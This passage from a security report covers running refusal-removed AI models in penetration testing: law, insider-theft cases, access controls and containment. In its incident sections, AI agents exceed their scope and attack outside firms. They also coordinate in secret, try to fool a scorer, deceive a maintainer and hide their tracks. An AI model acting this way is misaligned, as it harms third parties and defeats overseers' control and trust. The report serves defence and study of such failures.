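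| Stealing specially trained weights | The skills it paid to add, and perhaps client information | No |
| Taking outputs, such as working exploits | Attack tools that are ready to use | No, once the model has written them |
| Running an unapproved copy on a personal machine | Control of client data, and any record of the work | Rarely, since the employee chooses the copy |

Stolen weights are useful only to someone with the hardware to run them. They are most valuable if the organisation has fine-tuned the model on its own exploits or past engagements, since a thief couldn't download that version elsewhere. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so a stolen copy might also reveal details of a client's systems.

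Each exploit a model writes is another that could be stolen. A stolen exploit is easier to use than a stolen model because it is often a small file that runs on an ordinary computer. Brokers will also pay for a good one.

An employee may run an unapproved copy without meaning harm, perhaps because the official model is slow or access to it takes a week to arrange. Akerman describes an investigation by the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice in which a journalist used a free tool, Heretic, to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. An analyst could do the same at home and then paste in a log from a client's intrusion that contains working passwords. The organisation would have no record of this and no way to delete the data.

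### The law of authorised testing

Whether someone has used a model outside an authorised test depends on what the owner of the target system agreed to. In the United States and Britain, breaking into a computer without permission is generally a crime, whether or not the software used refuses any requests.

#### The United States

The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Under the definition reprinted by Legal News, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer.

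Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the policy applies when the available evidence shows that the person did good-faith security research and intended to do so. Penetration testers therefore have good reason to write down the purpose and limits of a test beforehand. A tester who runs an agent without refusals on a live system, with no network restrictions, might struggle to show that the work was designed to avoid harm.

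Under the same policy, the department will also decline to prosecute most cases in which someone merely exceeded a contractual authorisation, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). A tester who uses a forbidden technique on a client's server may therefore be more likely to face dismissal or a lawsuit than a federal charge. This does not apply to an attack on another company's server, because that company never authorised any testing.

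The policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't change the statute. It doesn't prevent a victim from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law, and the Justice Department can revise it.

#### Britain

Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, whether intentionally or recklessly. A tester who knowingly sends an agent to a system outside the scope could therefore commit a section 3 offence if the agent crashes it, even if the tester meant no damage. The position is less clear if the tester sets a permitted target and the agent moves on to another by itself, because the tester may not have known about the unauthorised access.

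The Act also covers tools. Section 3A, in the part headed *Computer misuse offences*, applies to any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form. That plainly covers an exploit and is probably broad enough for a model's weights. A person commits an offence by doing any of the following:

- making, adapting or supplying an article with the intention that someone use it in a computer-misuse offence;
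- supplying one in the belief that someone is likely to use it that way;
- obtaining one in order to commit such an offence or to pass it on for that purpose.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A company that abliterates a model only for authorised tests shouldn't be guilty of making or adapting an illegal article, since it doesn't intend an offence. Supplying one carries more risk, because a supplier can be guilty without that intent. For example, a manager could be guilty if they gave an exploit to a contractor they believed was likely to misuse it.

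When Parliament created the offence through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, obtaining an article was a crime only if the person meant to pass it on. The current wording also covers people who want it for themselves. An employee who downloads an altered model at home to attack a former employer could therefore break the law before attacking anybody.

Britain has no equivalent of the American policy on good-faith research. The government promised a legal defence for researchers in December 2025, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that people briefed on the plans considered it extremely narrow. It would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming it was real. They would also have to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people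 hold.

The plans would require accredited researchers to carry out tests personally. The Record notes that nobody had addressed whether an AI agent's work would qualify. An agent that scans on a researcher's instructions might count as a tool, like any other scanning program, or as someone else doing the test. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. In July, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* reported that the government still expected to make the change through a forthcoming National Security Bill.

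Testers who have the system owner's consent don't need this defence, but malware analysts might. The Record reports that accessing an attacker's servers to understand a campaign remains a crime in Britain, although security firms elsewhere do it routinely. An agent that finds a password in a malware sample and uses it to log in to the attacker's server could therefore create a legal problem for its operator. A senior police officer told one researcher who had entered a criminal's network not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but a company can hardly put that assurance in its instructions to staff.

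### What went wrong in three cases

Two court cases involve people who stole hacking tools from organisations that had strong reasons to guard them. In a third case, outsiders reportedly used a restricted AI model through a contractor's access. None of the three cases involved a model with its refusals removed.

#### Joshua Schulte and the CIA

Joshua Schulte was a developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds tools for breaking into computers. For a time he was also an administrator of one of the servers that held them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* reports that managers moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague in 2016, and that he used his administrator rights to give himself back control of a project he had lost. The agency noticed, warned him and ordered that administrator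 rights be transferred from developers to a separate division.

Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session before he lost his administrator rights, and the session kept working. On 20 April he used it to restore his privileges, copy the development archives from the backups, return the network to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files. He then sent the archives to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017. His 40-year sentence also covered other crimes, including child pornography offences.

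The most direct failure was in removing access. Managers had spotted the abuse and ordered access removed, but the order didn't end a session that was already open. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found much wider problems: users shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were open to people who didn't need them, and there were no effective controls on portable drives. The task force could estimate only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency learned of the loss about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it.

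The system met all the agency's requirements at the time. The task force blamed a habit of letting teams run their own "mission systems" outside the main IT department's control so they could move faster. A security team that sets up an abliterated model on a spare lab server is doing much the same thing, often for the same reason.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and too large to copy easily. The Justice Department later said that Schulte had stolen the entire archives, so it is uncertain how well that protection worked.

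Refusals would have made no difference. Schulte knew the commands he needed and already had the access to run them.

#### Peter Williams and L3Harris

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Between April 2022 and August 2025, he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker. The U.S. Department of Justice values his contracts with the broker at up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

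Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on a court document, reports that Williams copied the code onto a portable hard drive at offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. An air gap does little to stop an insider who can plug a drive into one of the machines.

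A second failure was that Williams oversaw the company's internal investigation, which allowed the thefts to continue. The investigation began in October 2024, when the company learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. It found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. A worker at Trenchant later said that Williams had suspended him in a video call and that the company had then fired him. He learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing exploits, which he denies. In June 2025, while the FBI was also investigating, Williams sold another tool for a promised $500,000.

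Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams's defence later argued he had sold only the products he thought "least likely to create harm". But Williams had admitted making at least one more sale after recognising that a South Korean broker was using his code. Even if the claim about his intentions is true, he had no control over who would use the tools.

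A model's refusals wouldn't have prevented the thefts, which involved only copying files, but they might have mattered slightly afterwards. Some of the contracts paid for support after the sale, because an exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw. A seller who lacked the skills to repair the exploit could ask a model to do it, and he might lose some of that income if it refused. However, unaltered models that help with exploit development are already available, so a refusal would be a minor obstacle at most.

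#### The Mythos Preview users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. The report relied on one unnamed person and documents. According to The Next Web, the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training data. "Leaked" is a little misleading, since the account describes people using the model where it was, not copying its weights. The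 group reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

If the account is right, the system didn't properly check whether each user was allowed to use this particular model. Knowing or guessing an address shouldn't be enough to get access. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), calls the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness" and also blames shared credentials.

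David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the companies Anthropic had chosen. He also said China must already have got in, but the only reason he gave was that a random online group had managed it.

This is the only one of the three cases in which refusals could have mattered much, because the outsiders gained access to a model rather than finished tools. If they had wanted to attack someone, any remaining refusals would have hindered them, and Anthropic could have cut off their access once it noticed them. An intruder who reached a model without refusals on a company's own server would not be hindered in this way.

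### Access controls for an engagement

The CIA task force called for extra protection for attack tools and for zero-day exploits, which target flaws that the software's maker hasn't fixed. It said the agency should separate knowledge, tools and people, and enforce "strict need-to-know access". The same advice applies to a model's outputs, because an exploit written by a model is as dangerous as one written by a developer.

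The task force was writing in 2017 about the CIA's own classified systems and didn't discuss AI, so applying the recommendation to the model itself is an extension. The reasoning still holds for a model that can produce such exploits on request. Several of the controls below go further than the recommendation and are based on what failed in the three cases.

#### Written permission and scope

Each engagement should begin with a document that lists the systems, the permitted techniques, the dates and the people who may run the model. Someone with authority over the systems has to sign it, and that may not be the organisation that uses them. A retailer, for example, may not be entitled to authorise an attack on servers it rents from a hosting company. The document should also state whether an agent may use passwords or new network addresses it finds, because an agent without refusals is likely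 to use them.

An organisation can prepare a standing authorisation for incidents on its own systems. Without one, paperwork could delay the response to an intrusion, as refusals used to.

#### Named users and short-lived keys

Each person needs a separate account. Shared administrator passwords were among the CIA's failings, and Brown also describes shared credentials in the Mythos case. When several people use one account, the organisation can't remove one of them without disrupting the rest, and it can't easily tell afterwards who did what.

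The account should give access to the model only with a key issued for a particular engagement. Suppose a firm has ten days to test an online shop. The key would work only for three named testers, connect them only to the environment built for that client, and expire on the tenth day. A tester who stole the key would have little use for it after that, and a colleague working for another client couldn't use it at all.

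When access expires, the system has to end open sessions as well as block new logins, or the firm will repeat the CIA's mistake with Schulte. The firm can test this by leaving a session running past the deadline and checking whether it still works.

#### A second person

The tester who runs the model shouldn't also be able to approve the engagement, widen its scope or issue the key. A dishonest tester would then need to deceive or recruit someone else. The rule has to cover senior managers, who often have the broadest access and are the hardest for staff to question. At Trenchant, the person responsible for the thefts also supervised the investigation into them. An investigation into a leak should therefore report to somebody who had no access to what leaked.

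A firm with two employees can't separate these roles very well, but it could ask the client to give the second approval, including for any change of scope.

#### Restricted tools

Much of the damage an agent can do depends on its tools. A trainer who writes phishing exercises needs a chat window, not an agent that can scan a network. A malware analyst may need to open dangerous files but not to send email. Happe and colleagues recommend built-in limits that stop an agent from taking data out or carrying out a malicious operation unless a human overseer explicitly authorises it. For the riskiest actions, the overseer should be someone other than the operator, because an operator who is also the overseer can approve anything.

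#### Custody of outputs and weights

Finished exploits should go into a store that only the relevant client's team can open. CIA staff could open old material indefinitely, which made a single theft much larger. A testing firm can reduce this risk by moving exploits to a restricted archive, or deleting them, once the client has fixed the flaws. Machines that can open the store shouldn't accept portable drives, and backups need the same protection as the originals.

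Specially trained weights need similar care. Users can send requests to a model without access to its files, so only the few people who maintain the server need that access, and copying the weights should require two of them. The model's size offers little protection, since even GLM-5.3 can fit on an ordinary portable drive. Some kinds of fine-tuning save their changes in a separate file that is far smaller than the model, and a thief might need only that file because anyone can download the rest.

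#### Removing access

The organisation should remove a person's access when their engagement ends, when they change jobs within the organisation and when they resign. Job changes are easy to overlook because the person still works there and may still need some of the same systems. Schulte's thefts followed a transfer between branches. Whoever removes the access should check for open sessions, keys stored in scripts, copied files and any rights the employee could grant to others, then confirm that the old account no longer works.

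These steps take time, and long delays could push staff to use an unapproved copy of a model at home. Staff have less reason to do so if the organisation issues a key within an hour of a signed request.

### Whether a public model needs guarding

Anyone can already get a model with its refusals removed, so restricting one inside a company may seem pointless. Akerman reports that the creator of Heretic, a tool that removes refusals, counts more than 3,500 models altered with it, downloaded 13 million times in total.

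The objection is right that guarding the weights against theft would be a waste of money. An employee who copies a publicly available abliterated model from the company's server could have downloaded the same model from the internet. Even if the company made the alteration itself, someone else could repeat it cheaply.

It is wrong about access to the running model, however. Few employees own hardware that can run GLM-5.3, so the company's server may give them a much stronger model than they could use at home. This advantage could shrink. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models achieved competitive results in penetration testing.

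The company's copy may also be connected to attack tools, clients' passwords and a network that clients expect attacks to come from. Clients sometimes tell their defenders to let a tester's traffic through. An insider who misuses that access gets past defences that would stop the same model running on a home computer, and the victim will trace the attack to the company.

The outputs of a publicly available model can still be confidential. Two people with the same model won't necessarily find the same flaws, particularly if one of them can show it a client's private source code. An exploit for an unpatched flaw in that code deserves strict protection even if the model that wrote it is available to everyone.

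A public model's weights also need protection against tampering. Someone who can change the file on the server could replace it with a backdoored copy that other staff then trust. Very few people should therefore have that ability, and the server should check the file's hash whenever it loads the model. Akerman advises organisations to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights of any model they run locally. This applies equally to a company that keeps its model's refusals, because an employee who can edit the weights can secretly remove the refusals.

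## Keeping the model inside its test environment

Access rules control who can start a model, but not which systems an agent reaches once it is running. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular disclosed that agents had attacked outsiders during safety tests. The staff who started those agents had permission to run the tests and meant no harm. The failures were in containment, the measures that keep an agent's activity within the systems it is supposed to work on.

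### How containment works

A company that tests a patch by attacking an unpatched copy in a lab can use five measures to keep the attack there.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems. A container is a lightweight sandbox whose programs share the core of the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a separate computer with its own core, which makes escape harder but not impossible.

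Egress controls limit the network traffic that can leave the sandbox. A strict policy blocks everything except traffic to named destinations, which in the lab might be the test server and a store of approved software packages. Each allowed service becomes part of the boundary, because an agent that takes over the service can reach whatever the service can.

Credentials are the passwords and keys the agent can use. In the lab, they should work only on the test server and expire when the test ends.

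Scope instructions specify which systems the agent may attack, which it must leave alone and what to do if it can't finish the task. They work only if the model follows them, whereas the other four measures are outside the model.

A stop switch lets a person end every running copy of the agent and cut off its access. Someone must have the authority to use it, and staff need to know beforehand when they should use it.

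### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the attack should expose. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test without its usual classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the two models as having "reduced cyber refusals". One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

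The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Many research jobs shared one login for it. Agents got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI didn't know about.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the store; around this time an internal team notices some disallowed access |
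| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The store fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI finds the break-in and rebuilds the store |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
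| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks ExploitGym from running |

#### The decisions to continue

The 27 June alert was a good opportunity to stop. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised against stopping. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have seemed less serious than it would have elsewhere.

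The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. It had removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the routes the agents had used. But agents still got their software through the rebuilt store, which could still reach the internet. They needed only one more unknown flaw to get online again, and they did so at 00:06 on 8 July. The company's incident leaders hadn't understood that agents were coordinating through the store, even though responders had found the messages in June. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

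#### What the agents did

Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online and took over a customer's test application at the cloud company Modal. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research servers, though OpenAI says the activity never affected customer data.

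Two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

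Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, in the hope of fooling it, although OpenAI's first disclosure had said that they were after the answers. OpenAI wasn't running the check they expected, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

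The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Neither account describes a decision at OpenAI to halt the attack, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until a week later.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read transcripts too long for people to read. They expect that some of the model's errors remain in the findings. The model's cyber classifiers interfered with this work at first, and OpenAI had to switch them off. Anthropic's safeguards had caused a similar problem when Hugging Face investigated the same intrusion.

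#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since removed the package store from this research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. Two separate layers of network controls surround those machines, so an agent that gets past one must still get past the other. High-risk jobs can't access the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of approved material for particular tasks. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring.

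The company also needed a better way to stop running jobs. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all jobs using the research model's family, but then found another version still running on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can halt tests across the company by job type, agent type or test task. A smaller organisation could start by listing every place its model is running.

### The UK institute's open connection

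AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

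In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

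Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining nine affected runs must therefore have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 leaves its scope in general, because all the runs used the same two ranges and influenced one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so a single bad run may have made others worse.

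AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. They could reach outside systems without escaping, because AISI had given them internet access.

#### How AISI explains it

AISI attributes the misbehaviour partly to the agents' persistence. They kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, and some of these involved deceiving people. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made this worse by leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI doesn't think the mistake explains everything, because some agents misbehaved even when they had enough information to solve the task properly.

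OpenAI (2026) reports that the instructions also didn't say what the internet connection was for, though they named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with safety training needed to be told this. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

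AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of an alert about unusual traffic, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. The institute now plans to restrict which internet destinations its cyber ranges can reach, as it already did for its other tests. It also plans to watch runs as they happen and check that each task has a legitimate solution. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

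In August, AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident and was still deciding what the review would cover. Anthropic plans to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself.

### Irregular's accidental connection

Irregular builds hacking tests for AI developers. In one set of tests, the instructions told agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second mistake. Staff had invented a company for agents to attack, but their checks missed that its name matched a real web domain. Most agents attacked the simulated company at the internal addresses they had been given, but a few targeted the real domain.

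Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic has given the fullest account.

#### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The incidents went differently with each model.

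- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
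- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the company was real.

Irregular says all the public disclosures share one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The accidental internet connection could be the shared issue, but the two companies' scenario counts don't match.

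Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, which took place in January but went unnoticed until August. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and another test built by the same partner.

The larger search also led Anthropic to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). In September, it also blamed the models' behaviour, naming "biased reasoning", in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task that could cause harm. The revised explanation fits the evidence better, because a false statement about the internet explains why agents started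 attacking real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real.

### Three different repairs

OpenAI's agents broke a boundary, AISI never drew one around the agents' internet use, and Irregular's was missing by mistake.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None, apart from software supplied through the package store | Open | None, according to the agents' instructions |
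| What the agents were told | To use only one named flaw in the target | Which networks were in scope, but not how to use the internet | That they had no internet access |
| Time from first outside activity to discovery | 11 days after the restart | Up to three days | Up to about seven months |
| Most direct repair | A second barrier that doesn't depend on the first | A short list of allowed destinations | A connection test before every run |

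Irregular's mistake is the easiest to prevent. Before an agent starts, a simple program inside the sandbox can try to contact a few outside addresses, and the system can cancel the run if any of them responds. The test should run every time, because someone may have changed the network since the last run. The test would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's containers had no direct outside connection for it to detect.

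AISI had to decide what the agents needed from the internet. If agents need only common hacking tools, staff can download these beforehand and block everything else. Testing whether an agent can find new tools itself requires wider access, but a list of allowed sites can still keep the agent away from sites where it could create accounts or contact people.

OpenAI's case is the hardest, because a list of allowed destinations would have included the package store. A security team should assume that an agent may take over any service it can reach. If the agent could then reach the internet or the company's main network, the team needs another barrier beyond that service.

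#### What to put in the instructions

Telling an agent that everything around it is simulated is risky because, if that's wrong, the agent has a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A safer instruction lists the permitted addresses and tells the agent to stop and report if it reaches anything else or can't complete the task. Anthropic thinks clearer limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet, though it hasn't reported testing this.

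ExploitGym's instructions had a different weakness. They restricted the method with a warning that an agent would fail if it used any flaw but the intended one, and many agents responded by looking for ways to hide their methods. According to METR, agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly because they expected it to help the other agents. Clear instructions are worth writing, but an agent with a reason to ignore them may do so.

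### How much the missing refusals mattered

None of these incidents is known to have involved a model with all its refusals removed. Anthropic says the models in its first three incidents kept their safety training and lacked only the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products. As METR understands it, neither OpenAI model was a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual safety training. OpenAI's phrase "reduced cyber refusals" suggests that at least some requests were less likely to be refused than usual, but the company hasn't said how much it reduced the research model's refusals.

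The incidents are therefore mainly evidence about switching off classifiers. Both developers say their public safeguards would have caught the behaviour, and METR thinks classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. That is probably true, but the same classifiers would also have blocked the test. OpenAI says its own classifiers would have flagged ExploitGym answers as unsafe. A security team that needs working exploits can't use a safeguard that blocks all exploits, so it would be more useful for that team to know why some agents left their scope when most did not.

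#### Impossible tasks

The clearest evidence comes from the tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%), but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

Some of that difference may arise because an agent that can't finish has longer to explore. Some of the 198 may also be very hard rather than impossible, though ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. AISI's faulty instructions support the same conclusion.

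#### Persistence and training

Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason more. Some could reason far more than its public products allow, and many ran for days. Persistence could explain the research model's dominance too, but the published figures don't include how many agents of each model OpenAI started, so they can't show which model was more likely to join.

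Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found cases where the research model had been rewarded in training for completing tasks by exploiting its environment, and this behaviour became more common over at least one of the training runs that produced the model. Refusal training might not have corrected this, because it teaches a model to turn down requests, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

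#### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents taking ExploitGym tried to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its basic research set-up with the software and standing instructions from its public products. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds.

This is promising, because any organisation can write better instructions. But the comparison changed the software and the instructions together and did not test the effect of refusals. OpenAI also says the rate "can drop" by this much, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one.

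Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and even rare behaviour was likely to appear in at least one. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would have remained. A single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and later discovered the way into the company's servers.

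#### Weighing the causes

Switching off classifiers made the incidents possible by letting agents write exploits, but it doesn't explain why they chose targets outside their tests. Impossible tasks, persistence and training explain that better in OpenAI's case, and a false belief about the internet explains much of what happened in Irregular's tests. Network access then determined whether the behaviour reached other people. A team can reduce all of these risks without removing the model's ability to write exploits.

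To properly measure how much refusals contribute, a researcher would have to run the same model with and without them on the same tasks and network. None of the published investigations did this.

### What this means for open-weight models

All the models in these incidents were closed, and their developers have since tightened their controls. An organisation that runs an abliterated GLM-5.3 does not benefit from those changes.

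Limited ability is unlikely to do much to keep a model out of real systems. In Irregular's tests, Claude got into real companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular says most leading models found the real website easy to break into. A capable open-weight model could probably do the same. OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown flaws, and it is less certain that GLM-5.3 could find those in an unfamiliar system. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits for known bugs, so a careful team shouldn't rely on the model's limitations to contain it.

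The effect of abliteration on an agent's restraint is harder to predict. Anthropic's internal model stopped when it identified its target as real. If that decision depends on the same internal pattern as an ordinary refusal, abliteration could remove it, but different kinds of refusal seem to have different patterns, so it might survive. Jones and colleagues found that even agents with their refusals intact rarely check a target and then decline to attack it, so refusals are weak protection in any case.

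Containment is easier at a smaller organisation's scale. A testing firm might run one agent for an afternoon while the person who started it watches. That agent has less time to explore and no other agents to help it. The risk of escape rises if the firm leaves a group of agents running over a weekend.

#### Testing whether an altered agent stays in scope

None of the incident reports tests whether an agent with its refusals removed stays in scope, but an organisation can run a small test itself. On a network with no outside connection, it can set up one server that the agent may attack and a decoy that the instructions place off limits. It then gives the original model and the altered copy the same tools, instructions and time, and measures the share of runs in which each touches the decoy. Some of the tasks should be impossible, because agents seem most likely to go out of scope when they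 are stuck.

A small test can reveal common problems without ruling out rare ones. If an agent leaves the decoy alone in all 300 runs, its true rate of touching it could still be about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of runs. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A test of a few hundred short runs would almost certainly have missed them, so a good result doesn't justify relaxing the network controls.

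### Isolated and classified networks

The strictest form of egress control is no outside connection. A model on an isolated network can't publish a package or contact a stranger. This is probably the best default for an organisation that writes exploits with a model whose refusals have been removed. The main drawback is inconvenience, because staff must bring in tools and updates by hand. Some tests also become less realistic. Irregular argues that certain attack scenarios need internet access because real attackers have it.

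Isolating a network from the internet doesn't protect the systems inside it. OpenAI's agents did serious damage on the company's own side of the boundary by taking control of research servers. If a company puts its model on the same isolated network as its source code or client records, an agent that escapes its sandbox can reach them without using the internet. The model should run on a separate network that holds nothing the organisation couldn't rebuild.

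People also carry files across an air gap. Peter Williams took exploits out of Trenchant's isolated network on a portable drive, and an agent's output can leave the same way. Someone should inspect everything that moves in either direction, including code an agent has written. A service that automatically fetches updates from outside would recreate the kind of indirect route that OpenAI's agents exploited.

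Classified networks add stricter rules about people and equipment, but the same limits apply. A classified network also holds far more valuable information than a test lab, and a red team may have orders to attack the network itself, as the NSA's red team reportedly did with Mythos. In that case, the sandbox can't separate the agent from its target, so the team has to rely more on narrow credentials, a written list of systems and a person ready to stop the run. The team must also be able to stop the model without its developer's help, because the developer can't access an isolated network.

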